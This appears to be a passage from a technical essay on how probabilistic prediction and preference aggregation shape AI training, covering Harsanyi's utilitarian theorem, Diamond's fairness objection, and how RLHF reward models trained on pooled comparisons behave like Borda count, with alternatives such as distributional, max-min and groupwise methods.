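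Training directly on the costs would not solve this, because 10,000 examples would still contain only about one disaster. With a separate probability, the user can at least check it against other evidence, such as a dedicated estimate of the rare event, or act on an upper bound. The two options break even at a probability of one in 100,000, so the safe alternative is the cautious choice until the evidence rules out any higher probability. By the rule of three, that would take about 300,000 trials without a disaster. If the costs are uncertain too, so is the break-even point.

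### Systems without a decision step

The defence depends on somebody or something weighing the outcomes before acting. A language model trained only with log loss predicts what people would write. If one person in a hundred would answer a question with an insult, a perfect model that samples its replies from its predictions insults one in a hundred of the users who ask it. Its probabilities are correct, but no step between prediction and reply takes account of how bad an insult is.

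A developer can add that step by having a program generate several replies, predict the consequences of each and choose one. This requires a different predictor, because how likely a person is to write a reply differs from how likely the reply is to help. The records needed to train it are also incomplete, since they show only what happened after the reply somebody gave, not what would have happened after the others. In RLHF, developers instead train the model to produce replies that score highly, which puts the value judgement back into the training objective.

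### Judgements about several outcomes at once

Correct probabilities for single outcomes may not be enough when a judgement depends on several of them. Suppose a hospital has 20 intensive care beds and admits 100 patients a week, each with a 10 per cent chance of needing one. If the patients' needs are independent, more than 20 patients need a bed in about 0.08 per cent of weeks. But suppose an outbreak that nobody can predict occurs in one week out of ten, and each patient's chance of needing a bed is 55 per cent in those weeks and 5 per cent in the others. Each patient's overall chance is still 10 per cent, but more than 20 patients now need a bed in about 10 per cent of weeks.

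A defender can reply that the hospital should train on the joint distribution. Log loss allows this, because it splits a week's outcomes into a sum over patients, as it splits a text into a sum over words:

$$-\log q(y_1,\dots,y_{100}) = -\sum_{i=1}^{100}\log q(y_i \mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}).$$

The model predicts each patient's outcome given the outcomes of earlier patients. It learns to raise the probability of intensive care for later patients when many of the first ones need it. The hospital can then simulate whole weeks from the model and apply any judgement to the number of patients without a bed.

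As with other large units, independent observations are scarce. A year of records would cover 5,200 patients but only about five outbreaks.

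## Averaging over people who disagree

Correct probabilities don't settle a decision if people disagree about how bad each outcome is. One patient may fear a false alarm more than a missed tumour, and another the reverse. A developer who trains a single system for both has to combine their judgements, and usually does so by averaging.

### Harsanyi's argument for adding up

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding up people's utilities in 1955. His theorem assumes that each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, so that person $i$ prefers the lottery with the higher expected value of some utility $u_i$. It assumes that society's preferences satisfy the same axioms, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everybody is. Society's utility must then be a weighted sum:

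$$W = c + w_1u_1 + w_2u_2 + \dots + w_nu_n.$$

If society also prefers any lottery that somebody prefers and nobody opposes, the weights can all be positive.

The proof relies on all these utilities being expected values. $W$ depends only on the list of individual expected utilities, because of the indifference condition. When two lotteries are mixed half and half, each individual's expected utility is the average of its values under the two lotteries, and $W$ is likewise the average of its own two values. The same holds for weighted averages when the lotteries are mixed in other proportions. Only a weighted sum of the individual expected utilities, plus a constant, has this property.

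The theorem doesn't specify the weights. Multiplying one person's utility by ten leaves that person's preferences unchanged and divides their weight by ten, so equal weights mean nothing until somebody decides how to compare one person's units of utility with another's. Amartya Sen and John Weymark also objected that a utility representing a person's choices between lotteries need not measure how well off that person is.

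### Diamond's coin

Peter Diamond attacked the premise about society's preferences in 1967. His objection applies to a hospital with one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, who each have a utility of 1 with the kidney and 0 without it. If the hospital is indifferent between giving it to Ann and giving it to Bob, the independence axiom implies that a coin toss is as good as giving it to Ann. Diamond thought the toss was better, because it gives Bob a fair chance.

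Harsanyi's defenders can reply that losing a fair toss and being passed over are different outcomes for Bob. If the utilities reflect the difference, the hospital can prefer the toss without violating independence. But an axiom rules out very little if an outcome's description can include how it came about. They can also reply that once the coin has come up for Ann, the hospital's preference for a toss seems to give it reason to toss again. Mark Machina answered that Bob has already had his chance, so the hospital has no reason to repeat the toss.

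Some alternatives to Harsanyi's sum are also sums over people. On the priority view, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, so we add up a function of each person's utility that rises more slowly as utility increases, such as the square root.

| Rule | Kidney to Ann | Coin toss | Additive over people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of expected utilities | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Expected sum of square roots of utilities | 1 | 1 | Yes |
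| Sum of square roots of expected utilities | 1 | 1.41 | Yes |
| Expected rank-weighted sum, 2/3 on the worse off | 0.33 | 0.33 | No |
| Smallest expected utility | 0 | 0.5 | No |

The third rule is consistent with Diamond's view and still gives each person a separate term, so his objection is to independence, not to additivity over people. The second rule keeps independence but can select an option that everyone likes less. If each person prefers an even chance of 0 or 4 to a certain 1.9, the rule still selects the certain 1.9, because the square root of 1.9 is about 1.38, while the square roots of 0 and 4 average 1. The last two rules violate separability, since how much one person's gain counts depends on how well off the others are. Leximin, which compares the worst-off people and breaks ties by comparing the next worst-off, satisfies separability but not continuity, so it can't be represented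 as a sum.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Developers who use RLHF rarely ask people for utilities. They show an annotator two answers to the same prompt and record which one the annotator prefers. The reward model then gives each answer $a$ a number $r(a)$, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns two such numbers into a probability:

$$\Pr(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)}+e^{r(b)}} = \sigma\bigl(r(a)-r(b)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

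Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent. Training minimises the average log loss over all $N$ comparisons,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} -\log\sigma\bigl(r(a_k)-r(b_k)\bigr),$$

where $a_k$ is the answer that the annotator preferred in comparison $k$. The formula doesn't include who made the comparison. If 60 per cent of annotators always prefer one answer and 40 per cent always prefer the other, the model treats them as one person who chooses the first answer 60 per cent of the time.

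### The ranking that the average produces

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this average ranks answers by Borda count, an old voting rule that scores each answer by its average rate of winning against the others. The result assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair is compared equally often, and that the reward model can give each answer any number. If no finite rewards minimise the loss, for instance because one answer always wins, adding a small penalty on large rewards restores a solution.

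To see why, let $p(a,c)$ be the share of annotators who prefer $a$ to $c$. At the minimum, the slope of the loss is zero for each reward, which gives

$$\sum_{c \ne a}\sigma\bigl(r(a)-r(c)\bigr) = \sum_{c \ne a}p(a,c)$$

for every answer $a$. The model therefore gets each answer's total win rate right, even if it gets individual pairs wrong. If $r(a)$ is greater than $r(b)$, the left side is larger for $a$ than for $b$, because $a$ has better predicted odds against every third answer and better than even odds against $b$. The right side must then be larger for $a$ too, so the rewards and the total win rates put the answers in the same order.

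Suppose 60 per cent of annotators rank three answers A, B, C and 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. If an answer gets 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for third, its average score equals the sum of its win rates against the other two. A averages $0.6 \times 2 = 1.2$ points, B averages $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 2 = 1.4$ and C averages 0.4. The reward model therefore puts B first, although a majority puts A first. The fitted rewards are about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C, so the model predicts that 42 per cent of people prefer A to B, when 60 per cent do.

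If the developer left C out of the comparisons, A would come first with 60 per cent of the votes. Each comparison has its own term in the loss, but the terms all use the same three rewards, so opinions about C can change the order of A and B. This also gives annotators a reason to lie about C. If the majority claimed to rank the answers A, C, B, then B would drop to 0.8 points, C would have 1.0, and A would win.

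### Missing strength of preference

B may still be the better answer. The same rankings are compatible with very different utilities:

| Utilities of A, B, C for the 60 per cent | Utilities of A, B, C for the 40 per cent | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.9, 0 | 0, 1, 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| 1, 0.1, 0 | 0.8, 1, 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.46 |

If people always choose the answer they prefer, both rows produce identical comparisons. Any method that learns only from those comparisons must give the same ranking in both cases, so it gets the order of average utilities wrong in at least one. Siththaranjan and colleagues use a similar example to prove that no method can always recover that order from comparisons alone.

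They describe a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most users would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students, but a minority would benefit greatly from knowing about it. Training on the pooled comparisons teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less.

Borda count can even rank answers differently from both majority vote and average utility. In another of their examples, the first answer has a utility of 10 for 60 per cent of people and 0 for the rest, the second has a utility of 3 for 90 per cent and 1 for the rest, and the third has a utility of 2 for everyone. The average utilities are 6, 2.8 and 2, and a majority prefers the first answer to each of the others. But the second gets more Borda points than the first, 1.3 against 1.2, because 90 per cent of people prefer it to the third, while only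 60 per cent prefer the first to the third.

The ranking by reward does match the ranking by average utility when people's utilities vary around the average in the same way for every answer, and independently between answers. Random mistakes by annotators with the same values might produce this kind of variation. A minority with different values usually won't, because its members differ from the majority more on some answers than on others.

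### Learning a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues train the model to output a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single reward. One version outputs the mean and variance of a bell curve, and another outputs probabilities for ten evenly spaced scores. The loss is still an average over pairs of answers, where the loss for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability that a score drawn for the preferred answer exceeds one drawn for the other.

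They tested this on comparisons published by Anthropic. Annotators had judged half of the comparisons by which answer was more helpful and the other half by which was more harmless. The prompts revealed which standard the annotators had used, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the other standard. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B as a reward model and gave it 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. Each pair contained a safe response and a harmful one.

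| Training labels and scoring | Harmful response scored higher (%) | Accuracy on helpfulness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, single reward | 52.4 | 72.6 |
| Harmlessness only, single reward | 3.7 | 49.5 |
| Both, single reward | 25.1 | 68.2 |
| Both, bell curve, mean score | 30.5 | 68.4 |
| Both, bell curve, lowest 1 per cent | 20.3 | 66.4 |
| Both, ten scores, mean score | 32.1 | 66.2 |
| Both, ten scores, lowest 1 per cent | 13.4 | 66.2 |

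The improvement came from judging each response by the score at the bottom 1 per cent of its distribution, which penalises responses that are good by one standard and terrible by the other. Learning a distribution didn't help by itself, since the mean scores did worse on jailbreaks than a single reward. The test covered only the reward models' scores, not chatbots trained on them.

The distributions also indicated how much the labels disagreed. In the bell-curve version, differences between answers accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in scores with helpfulness labels, 77 per cent with harmlessness labels and 53 per cent with both. A low percentage can warn a developer that a single reward averages over conflicting labels. The method still can't recover how strongly people feel, because both rows of the utility table would produce the same comparisons.

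### When everyone agrees and the reward model doesn't

Social choice theory, the study of how groups make decisions, tests voting rules against axioms. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) applies two of these axioms to reward models. Pareto optimality requires that if every annotator prefers one answer to another, the reward model ranks that answer higher. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some available ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the reward model produces that ranking.

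Borda count satisfies Pareto optimality, because an answer that everyone prefers to another has the higher win rate. It fails majority consistency in the example with answers A, B and C, where the majorities agree with the ranking A, B, C but the reward model puts B first.

Real reward models can't give every answer an arbitrary reward. Ge and colleagues study models that compute the reward as a weighted sum of an answer's features, and assume that each annotator's preferences also follow such a sum. They prove that minimising the Bradley–Terry loss, or any of a broad class of convex losses, can then violate both axioms.

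A small version of their construction shows how this happens. Suppose each answer has two features, $x$ and $y$. Two thirds of annotators score answers by $x+y$ and one third by $-x$. The four answers are $(2,1)$, $(1,1)$, $(0,0)$ and $(-0.001,\,0.0015)$. Both groups prefer the fourth answer to the third, but they disagree about every other pair. The reward with the lowest average loss is about $0.35x+0.17y$, which scores the fourth answer slightly below the third.

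The two answers are so similar that ranking them in the wrong order adds almost nothing to the loss, while a small improvement on the disputed pairs lowers it by more. Minimizing the average loss therefore reverses the pair everyone agrees on to fit the disputed pairs better. In this example, reweighting the average is enough to correct the order, for instance by counting the unanimous pair twenty times.

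*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) proves that Pareto optimality can still fail with more flexible reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded parameters. The paper also shows that the choice of comparisons can help. When the reward is a weighted sum, Pareto optimality holds under suitable assumptions if the differences between compared answers have equal length and point equally often in every direction, though majority consistency can fail even then.

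Ge and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't minimise a loss. It scores each answer by how many others it beats by majority vote, then fills the ranking from the top. Each place goes to the highest-scoring remaining answer that a weighted sum could put there without reversing any unanimous preference. This satisfies both axioms, but Ge and colleagues present it as theory and don't claim it would train better chatbots.

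A developer could also build axioms into training. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) surveys systems that learn a voting rule or an auction from data. It treats every loss function as an implicit rule for combining preferences, and axioms as requirements for the loss or the network. The network's design can guarantee some requirements. For example, a network that ignores the order of the voters must treat them alike. Other requirements are added to the loss as penalties, and may be violated without anyone noticing. Auction designers often penalise the most a bidder could gain by lying, but the program has to search for the most profitable lie, and a weak search underestimates the gain.

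### How much average utility comparisons can lose

Axioms don't measure how bad a violation is. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, therefore ask how much average utility a training method can lose. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility that any allowed policy could achieve to the average utility that the method achieves. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person follows their own Bradley–Terry model, choosing $a$ over $b$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(a)-u(b)))$. The higher $\beta$ is, the more reliably people choose the answer they prefer.

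When people's choices are partly random, they carry some information about strength of preference, because people choose less consistently between answers they value almost equally. But the information is distorted. At $\beta = 5$, a utility difference of 0.01 moves the probability 1.25 percentage points away from one half, while a difference of 1, which is 100 times as large, moves it 49.3 points, only about 39 times as far.

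A population can hide its best answer in this gap. For every person who values answer $a$ at 1 and all the others at 0, let there be about 39 who value $a$ at 0 and the others at 0.01. Every answer then wins half of its comparisons against every other, so the data give no clue which one is $a$, although its average utility is about 2.5 times that of the others. With one comparison per person and many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

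$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

which is 2.53 at $\beta=5$.

Nash learning from human feedback achieves this bound. It looks for a distribution of answers that no other allowed distribution beats in more than half of comparisons, rather than using a single reward. RLHF does worse. Its distortion at $\beta=5$ can exceed 2.53 but never 6.42 when there is no limit on how far the model may drift from its reference model, and can grow exponentially with $\beta$ when there is one.

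The exponential case depends on which pairs people compare. Nearly all its comparisons involve an answer $c$ that the trained model may almost never give. The reward model fits those comparisons by fitting the rare ones between $a$ and $b$ less well, so it gets the order of $a$ and $b$ wrong, even though they are the only two answers that matter for the final model.

### Max-min reward learning

Another response is to change how the developer combines people's preferences. In 2024 Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed MaxMin-RLHF, a form of worst-group training that uses rewards instead of losses. It sorts annotators into groups with similar preferences, learns a reward model for each group and trains the chatbot to maximise the lowest expected reward among the groups.

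If answer X is worth 1 to a 90 per cent majority and 0 to the minority, and answer Y is worth 0.7 to the majority and 0.6 to the minority, the average favours X by 0.90 to 0.69. The max-min rule favours Y, because its lowest reward is higher. But comparisons within a group determine only the differences between rewards, so adding 1 to both of the minority's rewards fits the data just as well. The lowest reward is then 1 for X and 0.7 for Y, and the max-min rule chooses X. A weighted average still chooses X, because the constant adds the same amount to both answers. The max-min rule therefore needs a common zero point for all groups as well as comparable units, and the comparisons determine neither.

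### Averaging, comparisons or a single reward

If people rated each answer by its utility instead of comparing answers, a developer could fit one reward to the pooled ratings by least squares. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this reward would equal each answer's average utility. This method still averages a loss over everyone and gives everyone the same reward, so neither feature explains why a Bradley–Terry reward model differs from average utility. The difference comes from the comparisons and the formula that the developer fits to them.

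Ratings bring back the problem of units, because one person's 7 out of 10 may be another's 9. An alternative is to collect repeated comparisons from each person and record who made them. If a person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the frequencies of those choices reveal the differences in utility. Comparing these differences between people still requires assuming that everyone has the same $\beta$, because without that assumption someone who chooses carefully looks the same as someone who cares a lot.

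Using a single reward for everyone also lowers utility in a way that better data would not fix. If half of all users value one answer at 1 and another at 0, and the other half value them the opposite way, any policy that treats everyone alike has an average utility of 0.5. A policy that can vary its answer by user can reach 1. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) uses this example to motivate a method that learns one policy for many overlapping groups, such as age groups and parents, from one comparison per person.

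They tested their method on comparisons simulated from 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. Distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with Nash learning for the whole population. Choosing a coffee at random gave 1.12, so for the worst-served group, a random choice was better than a single policy learned for everybody. The researchers had seen some of the data when they chose the groups, and picking one of four coffees is much simpler than writing an answer.

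Giving each group its favourite answer works when the answer affects only that group, as with coffee, but not when someone asks for help with a fraud. The person asking may be delighted with the answer, but the comparison leaves out the victim's preferences. A developer then needs one policy for people with opposed interests, even if their utilities are known exactly. If two users would each gain 6 from an answer and a third person would lose 10, giving it raises the total by 2. A judge who still refuses is rejecting the equal-weight sum itself, and more informative data would not change that.
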